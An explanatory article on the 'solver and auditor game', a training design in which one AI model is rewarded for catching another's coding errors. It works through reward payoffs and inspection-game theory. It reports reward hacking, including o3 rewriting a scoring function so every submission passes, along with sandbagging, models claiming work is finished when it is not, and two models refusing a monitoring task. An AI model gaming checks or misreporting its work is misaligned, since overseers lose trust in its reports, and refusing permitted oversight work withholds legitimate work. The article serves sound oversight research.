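# The Solver and Auditor Game: Rewarding One AI Model for Catching Another's Errors

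## What is the solver and auditor game, and what is it for?

The solver and auditor game is a way of training two AI models together. One model, the solver, is given a task and either answers or declines. The other, the auditor, checks the answer and earns a reward for flagging it if it is wrong. The game is meant to catch errors that people would miss, because AI models produce more answers than people can check, and their wrong answers often look just like their right ones. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) named the design and gave it its fullest treatment in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where they tested it on models that write code.

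### Why wrong answers get through

Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, some procedure gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This causes problems when the score measures something slightly different from what the developers want. In one common form of this training, people compare outputs, and a separate "reward model" learns to imitate their judgements and provides the scores. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the reward model learns that preference. A model trained against it gets better at sounding confident,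 whether or not the confidence is justified.

Plain right-or-wrong marking has a related fault. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a one-in-five chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so it should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this kind of scoring helps to explain why hallucinations, meaning confident and plausible falsehoods, persist despite much work to remove them. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. They also cite a test of factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. o4-mini attempted almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong,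 while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined. Both models are old by now, but the same incentive applies to any model marked this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made an earlier version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which says that training procedures as well as evaluations reward guessing.

The obvious remedy is to penalize errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining scores zero, a model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average by guessing. Guessing therefore beats declining only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3 points. But penalizing a wrong answer requires knowing that it is wrong, and most real work has no answer key.

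The wording of an answer also reveals little about whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a difference too small to be much use to a reader. The degree of hedging scored 0.56 at telling right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Confident guessing is a mild case of reward hacking, which *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines as improving a proxy reward through shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the visible test cases and returns the expected outputs without doing the computation. More reinforcement learning may make reward hacking worse. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found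 an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model after further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this as suggestive evidence from a single model family.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes similar behaviour in daily use, with models stopping early and claiming to have finished, playing down problems, and improving faster at making work look good than at making it good. The post rests on one researcher's experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is elsewhere. The researcher mainly blames the way training grades tasks that are hard to check.

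People could in principle catch these errors by reading everything, but there is too much to read. Every, a technology publication, reports that the number of proposed code changes for one infrastructure team at OpenAI rose five- to tenfold in a year, and that some came from colleagues who did not know the software they were programming. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more than people can thoroughly review. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz describes it as making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as fast as the AI's ability to produce it.

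Using a second model as the checker is a natural response, and it is already useful. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that it commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's Codex had written without human help, and that 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code. But Redwood Research found that AI reviewers sometimes accepted a persuasive write-up of work that had not succeeded, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact form of cheating to look for. Adding a checker therefore raises the question of what training should reward it for, and the solver and auditor game is one answer.

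### One round of the game

The game has four roles. The solver and the auditor are the two models in training. The judge decides whether a flag was right, and can be a set of software tests, a human, another model, or a debate between models. The principal is the person or organisation that designs the game and whose goals it should serve. The principal takes no part in a round, but decides how good or bad each possible outcome is and looks for rewards that will move the two models towards the good ones.

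Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty. The solver writes a function that adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are. Given 2 and 4, it correctly returns 3. Given an empty list, it divides by zero and crashes. The auditor sees the task and the code, and writes a one-line test asserting that the average of an empty list equals 0. The judge runs the code against both a set of reference tests and the auditor's test, and the code fails both. Because the solver's answer was wrong and the auditor's test exposed the error, the round ends in a correct catch.

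Agarwal and colleagues set up their coding experiments this way. The solver writes a Python program or declines. The auditor writes a single "assert", a line that raises an error if a stated condition is false, or declines. The auditor is told to write a line that a correct program would pass and that this program would fail if it has a bug. A flag in this version therefore comes with evidence that a computer can run.

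If either model behaves differently, the same task can end in four other ways.

| Solver | Auditor | Judge's finding | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the empty list | Stays silent | The code is right | Correct and unflagged |
| Forgets the empty list | Tests the empty list | The code is wrong and the test exposes it | Correct catch |
| Forgets the empty list | Stays silent, or tests only 2 and 4 | The code is wrong and nothing exposed it | Silent failure |
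| Handles the empty list | Insists that 2 and 4 average to 4 | The code is right and the test is mistaken | False positive |
| Declines to answer | Has nothing to inspect | There is nothing to settle | Abstention |

An auditor can inspect the code, suspect a problem and still test the wrong input. The result is a silent failure, which leaves the principal no better off than if the auditor had never looked. False positives are also harmful, because somebody has to investigate complaints about code that is fine. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they reasoned that developers will bypass a noisy tool. Abstention is safe and, in moderation, welcome, but a solver that avoided errors by declining every task would be useless.

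The main reason for rewarding more than the final answer is that a correct catch and a silent failure can involve exactly the same faulty function. A score based only on the answer gives the solver the same failing mark in both cases and gives the auditor nothing for finding the bug. The difference matters a great deal to the principal. After a catch, somebody knows an input that breaks the function and can send it back for repair, but after a silent failure the function goes into use and crashes on the first empty list it receives. Agarwal and colleagues therefore base rewards on how the whole round ends. The solver's reward for a wrong answer can then depend on whether the auditor exposed it, and the auditor's reward on whether its flag held up.

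The solver and auditor take turns training throughout the game. The solver trains for a while against a frozen auditor, and then the auditor trains on fresh answers from the updated solver, which gives it a chance to learn to catch new kinds of error. A checker that never changes is vulnerable to reward hacking, because the solver isn't penalized for errors the checker consistently misses, and training tends to find those errors.

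The coding experiments are an odd showcase for the idea because they don't need an auditor to find out which programs are wrong during training. The judge can easily check every answer by running the reference tests. But the experiments can show whether rewards of this kind produce a solver that declines when it would probably fail and an auditor that keeps looking for errors. Those habits would be useful later, on tasks without reference tests.

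The practical case for an auditor is stronger when the judge is expensive, such as a human expert who can spend an hour on each answer. For such settings, Agarwal and colleagues propose a division of labour, which they have not yet tested. The cheaper auditor screens every answer, and the judge reviews every answer it flags, plus a hidden random share of the others. If the auditor is good at spotting errors, the judge's time then goes mostly to the answers most likely to need review.

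### Where the design comes from

Rohit Agarwal, Joshua Lin, Mark Braverman and Elad Hazan, of Princeton, released their paper in May 2026, and its fifth version dates from late November. Hazan also explained the less technical side of the argument in a companion post. The four do not claim to have invented pairing a model that writes with a model that checks, and they cite several earlier systems that train a code writer together with a test writer. Those systems typically fix each model's rewards in advance. Agarwal and colleagues treat the choice of rewards as the design problem, and they judge a set of rewards by the behaviour the two models settle into after adapting to it.

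The solver and auditor game is easily confused with "auditing games", in which investigators search a model for a flaw that somebody planted on purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for example, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams look for a secret goal that a fifth group had trained into a model. In the solver and auditor game, the auditor is itself a model in training that inspects one answer at a time, and nobody plants a flaw for it to find.

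Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend, asks what values a model should have and how to instil them. Agarwal and colleagues start from the economics of law enforcement, which explains misconduct by what offenders expect to gain and what they expect to lose if caught, and leaves their character aside. The game applies this idea to AI: well-chosen rewards, backed by an auditor, can produce much of the good behaviour that others try to get by shaping a model's values. A coding model that would otherwise submit a plausible but broken program might learn to decline the task because broken programs tend to reduce its reward, whatever its attitude to honesty.

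In the paper, an "incentive" means only what training reinforces. The argument therefore doesn't require a model that schemes or calculates its odds, though talk of offenders and penalties can suggest one. When the auditor catches a wrong answer and the solver loses reward, the next training adjustment makes similar answers a little less likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the solver may come to behave as if it weighed the risk of getting caught, without actually doing so.

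How widely the claim holds depends on the judge. Where a trustworthy check exists, training can favour good answers without anyone settling what the model values, and the argument looks sound. But many worries about AI concern work that nobody can check well, where there is no reliable basis for rewards. Developers would have to hope that habits learned on checkable tasks carry over to this work, which is close to what other researchers mean by giving a model good values. The two approaches therefore seem more complementary than the contrast between incentives and values suggests. Agarwal and colleagues note that the method needs a verdict from outside the game, and that "it does not solve the problem of obtaining reliable supervision".

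## What does each outcome pay, and how do the payments change behaviour?

Each of the five possible outcomes of a round has a principal value, which scores how good the outcome is for the principal, and rewards that the solver and the auditor receive in training. A reward profile lists both models' rewards for every outcome. The table shows the principal values that Agarwal and colleagues chose and the rewards in their default profile.

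| Ending | Principal value | Solver's reward | Auditor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and unflagged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 for declining to flag |
| Correct catch | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abstention | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
| False positive | −0.3 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Silent failure | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0 for declining to flag, −0.15 for a test that misses the error |

### What the principal wants

A correct answer that passes without a flag scores highest because the principal gets working code and nobody spends time on a review. A correct catch scores half as much because the code still needs repair. Abstention scores slightly above zero, a false positive loses points for the needless review, and a silent failure scores lowest. In the coding experiments, Agarwal and colleagues gave 0.0 to any answer that ran past the length limit, because software can detect an unfinished answer.

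The score for a false positive is surprisingly harsh, because the solver has written a correct program and the principal still has it once the judge has cleared it. The drop from 1.0 to −0.3 implies that the review causes a loss of 1.3 points, which is more than the program was worth. That could be right when the judge is a panel of experts or a long debate, and Agarwal and colleagues say the figure represents such settings. But a loss that large is much too high for the coding experiments, where the judge is a set of quick automatic tests.

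The solver's score of 0.5 for a caught error seems generous. Agarwal and colleagues describe abstention as preferable to a wrong answer, but under their scoring this holds only if the auditor misses enough errors. If the auditor catches a fraction *c* of wrong answers, a wrong answer scores 0.5*c* − (1 − *c*) on average, which exceeds the 0.1 for abstention once *c* passes about 73%. With a perfect auditor, a solver that submitted broken code for every task would average 0.5 per task, compared with 0.1 for one that declined them all. A catch probably deserves 0.5 only when the failing test helps somebody repair the program.

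Agarwal and colleagues treat the five numbers more as an ordering than as exact amounts, but they compare systems by average principal value, so the sizes matter too. Suppose a bold system answers all 100 tasks in a set, gets 70 right and fails silently on 30. A cautious system declines 60 of the tasks, gets 35 right and fails silently on 5. The bold system scores 40 points in total and the cautious one 36. If each silent failure subtracted 2 points instead of 1, the five outcomes would stay in the same order, but the bold system would score 10 and the cautious one 31. Anyone who uses the design therefore has to decide how heavily to penalize silent failures.

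### Why the rewards differ from the values

The solver's rewards don't follow the principal's preferences. The principal would much rather have a catch than a silent failure, yet the solver loses a point for a catch and gains a tenth of a point for a silent failure. The mismatch is justified because the auditor's work is what makes a catch valuable, and rewarding the solver for a catch would teach it to write bugs that are easy to find.

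Rewards are only a means of steering the models, so whether a reward profile is good depends on how well the models trained with it score, not on how balanced or sensible it looks.

The 0.1 for a silent failure still looks odd, since it rewards the solver for a bug. In the simplified game that Agarwal and colleagues analyse mathematically, the reward is even larger. A wrong answer that nobody audits earns the solver as much as a correct one, because nobody has discovered the error. The same is true of much ordinary work. The coding profile can be stricter because the reference tests mark every program, whether or not the auditor flags it. It gives a silent failure the same 0.1 as an abstention, so a solver whose wrong guess escapes the auditor does no better than if it had abstained.

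### When it pays the solver to answer

Suppose that the solver has probability *p* of being right and that the auditor catches a fraction *c* of wrong answers. Under the default profile, a right answer earns 1.0. A wrong answer earns −1.0 if the auditor catches it and 0.1 if the auditor misses it, which averages out at 0.1 − 1.1*c*. The average reward for answering is therefore

*p* + (1 − *p*)(0.1 − 1.1*c*),

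against a certain 0.1 for declining. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the solver's break-even confidence:

*p* = 1.1*c* / (0.9 + 1.1*c*).

With no auditing, *c* and the break-even point are both zero, so the solver should answer everything. If the auditor catches half of the errors, the solver should answer when its chance of being right is above about 38%, and if the auditor catches all of them, above 55%. A solver with a 40% chance of being right earns an average of 0.46 by answering if nobody audits it, 0.13 if the auditor catches half of its errors, and −0.2 if the auditor catches them all. It would do better to decline only in the last case.

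This is the same calculation as for an exam that deducts points for wrong answers, except that the average deduction depends on how good the auditor is and what the solver gets for errors the auditor misses. If a missed error earned the full 1.0, as in the simplified game, and the other rewards stayed the same, a solver whose auditor caught half of its errors should answer whenever its confidence was above 10%, instead of 38%.

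Agarwal and colleagues made seven more profiles by changing entries in the default one, and five of these alter the solver's rewards. The same algebra gives the break-even confidence for each.

| Profile | Solver's rewards that differ from the default | Auditor catches no errors | Auditor catches half | Auditor catches all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 0% | 38% | 55% |
| "medium_abstain" | Abstention 0.2 | 11% | 45% | 60% |
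| "high_abstain" | Abstention 0.55 | 50% | 69% | 78% |
| "strict_solver_catch" | Catch −1.8, hidden error −0.2 | 25% | 55% | 68% |
| "lenient_solver_catch" | Catch −0.4, hidden error 0.35 | 0% | 12% | 36% |
| "silent_failure_penalty" | Hidden error −0.55 | 42% | 49% | 55% |

The "silent_failure_penalty" profile depends least on the auditor, since its break-even point moves only from 42% to 55% as the auditor goes from useless to perfect. But penalizing hidden errors requires finding them, so without reference tests the principal would have to send some unflagged answers to the judge.

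Under "lenient_solver_catch", a hidden error earns the solver more reward than declining, so an unaudited solver should answer even when it is certain to be wrong. The profile could still be useful for a while if the solver had become so cautious that it hardly answered anything.

These figures all assume that the solver can adjust its behaviour to its chance of being right. A solver that can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones is equally confident in every task, so it can do no better than answer everything or decline everything. Whether the game produces useful caution therefore depends partly on how well the solver can recognise tasks it is likely to fail.

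### When it pays the auditor to flag

Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, given everything the auditor can see. Assume for now that every flag is well formed, that a flag on a wrong answer always exposes the error, and that a flag on a right answer is always a false positive. Under the default profile, the auditor earns *q* − (1 − *q*) on average by flagging. It earns 0.05(1 − *q*) on average by staying silent, because it gets a small reward for leaving a right answer alone. Flagging is better when *q* is above 1.05/2.05, or about 51%.

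The general form of this result covers the other profiles. Compared with staying silent, the auditor loses *A* by flagging a correct answer and gains *B* by flagging a wrong one. It should flag when *q* is above *A*/(*A* + *B*).

| Profile | Loss from flagging a correct answer (*A*) | Gain from flagging a wrong answer (*B*) | Flag when the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "audit_seeking" | 0.55 | 1.9 | 22% |
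| "silent_failure_penalty" | 1.0 | 1.35 | 43% |
| Default | 1.05 | 1.0 | 51% |
| "false_positive_averse" | 1.8 | 0.75 | 71% |

For example, under "audit_seeking" the auditor receives 1.7 for a catch and loses 0.2 for staying silent about a wrong answer, so the gain from a catch is 1.9. It loses 0.55 for a false positive and receives nothing for leaving a correct answer alone. The four profiles missing from the table change only the solver's rewards, so their threshold is the default 51%.

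The principal's values for each outcome also imply a threshold for flagging. A flag on a wrong answer turns a silent failure into a catch and gains the principal 1.5 points, while a flag on a correct answer loses the principal 1.3 points. The principal therefore benefits on average from a flag when the chance of error is above 1.3/2.8, or about 46%. The default profile's threshold is close to that. The thresholds of 22% and 71% are far from it, which makes sense if those profiles are meant to correct an auditor that has become too quiet or too noisy.

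In the coding game, however, the auditor flags an answer by writing a test, and the thresholds depend heavily on how well it writes tests. Under the default profile, the auditor loses 0.15 points if its test fails to expose a real bug, but nothing if it stays silent about the same bug. If its tests exposed only half of the bugs they targeted, its threshold would rise from 51% to 71%.

A more skilful auditor risks much less by testing correct code. If it writes a true statement about what the program should do, correct code passes the test, and the auditor gives up only the 0.05 it would have earned by declining. An auditor that never wrote a mistaken test and always exposed any bug should write a test whenever the chance of error was above about 5%.

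The heaviest penalty in the default profile is 2.0 points, for output that isn't a valid test. If a third of an auditor's tests were invalid, flagging wouldn't be worthwhile even when the answer was certain to be wrong. The same profile can encourage a competent auditor to flag errors but teach one that often writes invalid tests to stop flagging, which is a reason to be wary of choosing a profile before seeing how well the auditor writes tests.

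### Why a false positive needs a price

Suppose the auditor received no penalty for a false positive and no reward for staying silent. It could never lose by flagging, so it should flag every answer. It would catch every error, but the judge would have to review every answer, just as if there were no auditor.

Even an accurate auditor needs a penalty for false alarms, because correct answers usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the auditor catches 98% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. It catches 98 of the 100 wrong answers but also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about one flag in six is justified. If 20% of the answers were wrong, the same auditor would catch 1,960 errors and raise 400 false alarms, and about five flags in six would be justified.

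With the principal values above, the auditor in the 1% case lowers the principal's score from 9,800 points to about 9,300. Its catches add 147 points, at 1.5 each, but its false alarms subtract about 644, at 1.3 each. The auditor raises the score only when more than about 4% of answers are wrong.

That verdict depends heavily on the penalty for a review. If the penalty for a needless review were 0.1 points instead of 1.3, the false alarms would lose only about 50 points and the auditor would be well worth having. The comparison also holds the solver's error rate fixed, which makes having no auditor look better than it would be. By the earlier arithmetic, an unaudited solver should guess at everything under the default profile, so more of its answers would be wrong.

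Penalizing false positives during training should make the auditor more selective. In the 1% case, a flagged answer has about a 17% chance of being wrong, which is below the threshold for flagging in every profile, even the 22% threshold in "audit_seeking". An auditor with no better evidence than that would get more reward by not flagging. If it could tell strong evidence from weak, it would learn to flag only the strong cases, which would reduce false alarms but miss some errors.

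### False alarms in practice

AI auditors already face this trade-off in real work. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well models could find misbehaviour in the logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The logs record an agent's actions and often its reasoning, and there can be far too much for people to read. Hall and Thompson describe a hacking incident in which a swarm of agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and spent roughly $400,000 on having AI read the evidence. Its investigators warned that their AI analysts were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

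For their own test, Hall and Thompson used MALT, a collection of logs that METR (2025) had assembled to check whether its automatic monitors worked. MALT contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research, and people reviewed 2,690 of the runs. Some runs contain reward hacking, and others contain sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In one reward hack, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system that solved a programming problem, but it rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

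Hall and Thompson gave the logs to two models that METR had already tried as monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and to the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

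When the auditors flagged 5% of innocent logs, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In METR's earlier tests, the best monitors had caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour at the same false-positive rate. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the newer study, gives catch rates of about 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which means three in five flags were mistaken. An auditor that caught 98% of bad logs and flagged 5% of good ones would produce that ratio if about 3% of the logs were bad.

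Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The earlier example, in which the auditor flagged 593 of 10,000 answers (5.93%), shows why estimating is easier. Someone who knew that the auditor caught 98% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct answers could calculate from this that the true error rate was 1%, without knowing which answers were wrong. But the estimate would be only as accurate as those two rates, which can change when the auditor moves to a new kind of work.

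The catch rates call for some caution, particularly for sandbagging. METR found no serious natural examples, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model delete references to that instruction from the recorded reasoning. METR warns that these cases are often obvious and that real ones could be subtler. The reward hacking examples are more natural, but MALT has only 103 unprompted ones. METR also says that MALT can't show how common either behaviour is in general, and the number of false alarms per catch depends heavily on that.

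METR found that seeing an agent's reasoning helped monitors a lot with sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because a reward hack has to appear in the agent's output. This is encouraging for the solver and auditor coding game, where the auditor sees only the problem and the finished program. The auditor may not need much more to catch reward hacks, though it would struggle to tell a deliberate failure from an honest one.

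METR and Hall and Thompson used existing models with written instructions and didn't train them with rewards. OpenAI did train a reviewer with the cost of false alarms in mind. Trębacz and colleagues wanted each comment on a code change to be worth the developer's attention, and they express its expected benefit as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

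This has the same form as the auditor's expected reward in Agarwal and colleagues' simplified game, where the auditor gets a reward for a catch, a penalty for a false positive and a deduction for every audit. The coding profiles have no such deduction, but the 0.05 reward for leaving a correct answer alone has a similar effect.

Suppose a bug would do 10 units of harm, checking a comment takes effort worth 1 unit, and a false alarm does 2 more units of harm. Under the formula, a comment is then worth making when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If the bug would do only 2 units of harm, the chance has to be above 75%. A comment on a typing error in somebody's private research notebook may not be worth making even if it is certainly right, because the effort of reading it outweighs the harm from the error. The Princeton profiles give the same reward for every catch, whether the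 program crashes on one rare input or never works.

The right penalty for a false alarm also depends on who has to deal with it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used only to train a code-writing model can be over-sensitive, because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible, but a reviewer that comments on people's work has to be more selective. They warn that one checker might do both jobs badly, and that a code-writing model trained too hard to pass its checks could become overly cautious, so they made reviewing for people a separate task in training. The warning also applies to the solver and auditor game if the auditor is meant to keep working after training, when a mistaken flag takes up a person's time instead of a computer's.

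False alarms can also be reduced without raising the penalty for them. Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's instructions from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to reporting as much as possible, but instructions that reduced false alarms also reduced the number of real bugs it found. When they let GPT-5 read the whole code repository and run the code, however, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Training it specifically for code review helped further, and extra computing time mostly reduced false alarms.

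Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the trained reviewer's comments. This rate only roughly measures how often the reviewer was right, because a busy author may ignore a good comment or act on a harmless but unnecessary one.

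## Why does a well-behaved solver weaken its auditor?

The auditor earns its reward by catching errors. As the solver becomes more reliable, more audits end with the judge clearing a correct answer, so auditing brings in less reward and training makes it rarer. Once the auditor stops auditing, the solver no longer loses reward for being careless. Agarwal and colleagues build their theory around this tension. A heavier penalty for errors deters the solver from making them, but it can also leave the auditor with too few errors to find.

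### A model with two players

The theory starts from a simple version of the game. In each round, the solver must answer. It either behaves well and gives a right answer, or cuts corners and gives a wrong one that looks right. The auditor either audits the answer by sending it to a judge that is always correct, or lets it through. Six numbers represent what the two models gain and lose, with example values chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

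| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Solver's reward for an answer that the judge clears or never sees | 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward when an audit exposes a wrong answer | −1 |
| Ω (omega) | Solver's extra gain from cutting corners, whether or not there is an audit | 0.5 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a wrong answer | 1 |
| r_fp | Auditor's loss for auditing a right answer | 1 |
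| r_audit | Auditor's cost for any audit | 0.2 |

Ω is the solver's temptation. Agarwal and colleagues include it because ordinary training can itself favour plausible guesses. Without this temptation, the solver would have no reason to cut corners even if nobody checked, because a right answer would earn just as much.

Let *a* be the probability of an audit. A solver that behaves well always receives r_A. If it cuts corners, it gains Ω, but with probability *a* it receives r_M in place of r_A. Cutting corners therefore gains Ω and loses *a*(r_A − r_M) on average, and good behaviour is the better choice when

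*a* > Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The penalty gap, r_A − r_M, is the amount the solver loses when an audit exposes it. In the example the gap is 2, so the solver should behave well if the auditor checks more than 25% of answers.

Now let *g* be the share of rounds in which the solver behaves well. An audit earns the auditor (1 − *g*)r_catch − *g* r_fp − r_audit on average, and letting the answer through earns nothing. Auditing is worthwhile when

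*g* < (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

In the example this comes to 0.8/2, or 40%. The auditor should keep auditing only while more than 60% of answers are wrong, which is a poor standard for a checker. The threshold is so high partly because the auditor loses more from a wasted audit than it gains from a catch, and partly because this auditor chooses how often to audit without reading the answers.

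### Why the players don't settle

Consider what happens if each player makes the same choice every time.

| Solver | Auditor | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts corners | Never audits | The auditor, which would get 0.8 instead of 0 by auditing |
| Cuts corners | Always audits | The solver, which would get 1 instead of −0.5 by behaving well |
| Behaves well | Always audits | The auditor, which would get 0 instead of −1.2 by stopping |
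| Behaves well | Never audits | The solver, which would get 1.5 instead of 1 by cutting corners |

Each change leads to the next row, and the last change leads back to the top row. The game has no pure equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of fixed choices, at least one player would do better by switching.

Exceptions require unusual rewards. The auditor will ignore a solver that always cuts corners if auditing lowers the auditor's reward by at least as much as a catch raises it. The solver will cut corners under constant auditing if the temptation is at least as large as the penalty gap. The auditor will keep auditing a well-behaved solver only if auditing right answers doesn't lower its reward. The principal's preferred outcome, a solver that behaves well without any audits, is an equilibrium only when Ω is exactly zero.

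### The balance point

In the ordinary case the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both players vary their choices. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare this kind of game to a penalty kick in football. A kicker who always shot to the left would soon face a goalkeeper who always dived that way, so both have to mix. The solver and the auditor balance when each acts just often enough to leave the other with nothing to gain by changing:

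good-behaviour rate = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

These are the two thresholds from before. Each contains only the *other* player's rewards, so the solver's good behaviour depends on what the auditor earns, and the amount of auditing depends on what the solver stands to gain or lose. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Good behaviour | Audit rate | Wrong answers that escape, as a share of all answers |
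|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 4 | 40% | 12.5% | 52.5% |
| Temptation halved to 0.25 | 40% | 12.5% | 52.5% |
| r_catch raised to 3 | 70% | 25% | 22.5% |
| r_fp raised to 3 | 20% | 25% | 60% |

Doubling the penalty gap improves the solver at first. But the auditor then finds fewer errors, so it audits less. Once the audit rate has halved, the average penalty for cutting corners returns to its original level, and so does the solver's error rate. The principal ends up worse off than before, with as many wrong answers and fewer of them caught.

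Reducing the temptation has the same effect, which is more troubling. Developers might reduce Ω by giving the solver better values or by removing a flaw from its earlier training. In this model, the auditor would then check less carefully until the solver was as careless as before, unless the temptation were gone completely. Efforts to improve a solver's character could therefore be partly wasted if its auditor's rewards stayed the same.

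Changing the auditor's rewards works much better. Tripling the reward for a catch halves the share of wrong answers that escape. Tripling the penalty for a false positive raises that share, because auditing is then worthwhile only if the solver makes more errors. The penalty that stops the auditor from flagging everything therefore also lowers the standard for the solver.

### The paradox of penalties

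This is an old problem outside AI. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed arms-control inspections as a game between an inspector with a limited number of visits and an opponent looking for a chance to break the agreement. Later writers applied such "inspection games" to policing, where the results conflicted with the standard economic theory of crime.

That theory goes back to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. In Rauhut and Junker's notation, an offender gains *g* from a crime and faces a probability *c* of a penalty *p*, so the crime is worthwhile if *g* is greater than *cp*. Raising either the penalty or the chance of detection should reduce crime. In 1974 Becker and George Stigler argued that enforcers, who may take bribes or collude with offenders, also need rewards large enough to make honesty worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues use both ideas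 in their game.

Becker's calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed, the way a farmer can treat the chance of rain. George Tsebelis, a political scientist, objected in 1989 that police officers respond to how much crime there is. He called the mistake of ignoring this response the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), he concluded that under a wide variety of conditions a heavier penalty leaves crime unchanged at equilibrium and makes enforcement less frequent. Reducing crime would instead mean changing the payoffs of the police. The row for the doubled penalty gap in the table above shows the same result.

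Tsebelis's critics attacked the set-up of his game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), William Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly and Peter Ordeshook argued that two players aren't enough, while Tsebelis defended his analysis. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), also in a paper titled *Crime and Punishment*, found that Tsebelis's result holds in some games and fails in others. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis obtained the result again in two further models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two choices. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds the game using findings mostly from Britain, concludes that severity may affect offending after all, though less dependably than incentives for people who obey the law.

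Bianco's objection probably matters less for AI training than for policing. People who meet repeatedly can build reputations and make threats. In the Princeton experiments, training reinforces whatever earned a reward in a single round, so neither model benefits from giving up reward now to influence the other later. Ordeshook's point is harder to dismiss because a real system might have several auditors, each of which could leave the work to the others.

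Rewarding the inspector can also backfire. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, assumes that the inspector is a "Stackelberg leader", a player that commits to a policy first and knows that the other player will respond to it. Under this assumption, stronger incentives to enforce the law produce more offences.

Suppose we change the example above so that the auditor announces its audit rate in advance and loses 1 point whenever the solver cuts corners, which gives it a reason to want good work. If it audits slightly more than 25% of answers, the solver behaves well and the auditor loses about 0.3 points per round on needless audits. If it audits slightly less than 25%, the solver always cuts corners and the auditor loses about 0.8 points per round, even after counting its catches, so it should choose the higher rate.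 But if the reward for a catch rises from 1 to 5, the auditor gains about 0.2 points per round at the lower rate, and it does better to let the solver keep cutting corners so that it has something to catch.

*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) reports a related result for monitors who strongly want to curb crime for its own sake. Paying them more for each detection leads to less monitoring and more misbehaviour.

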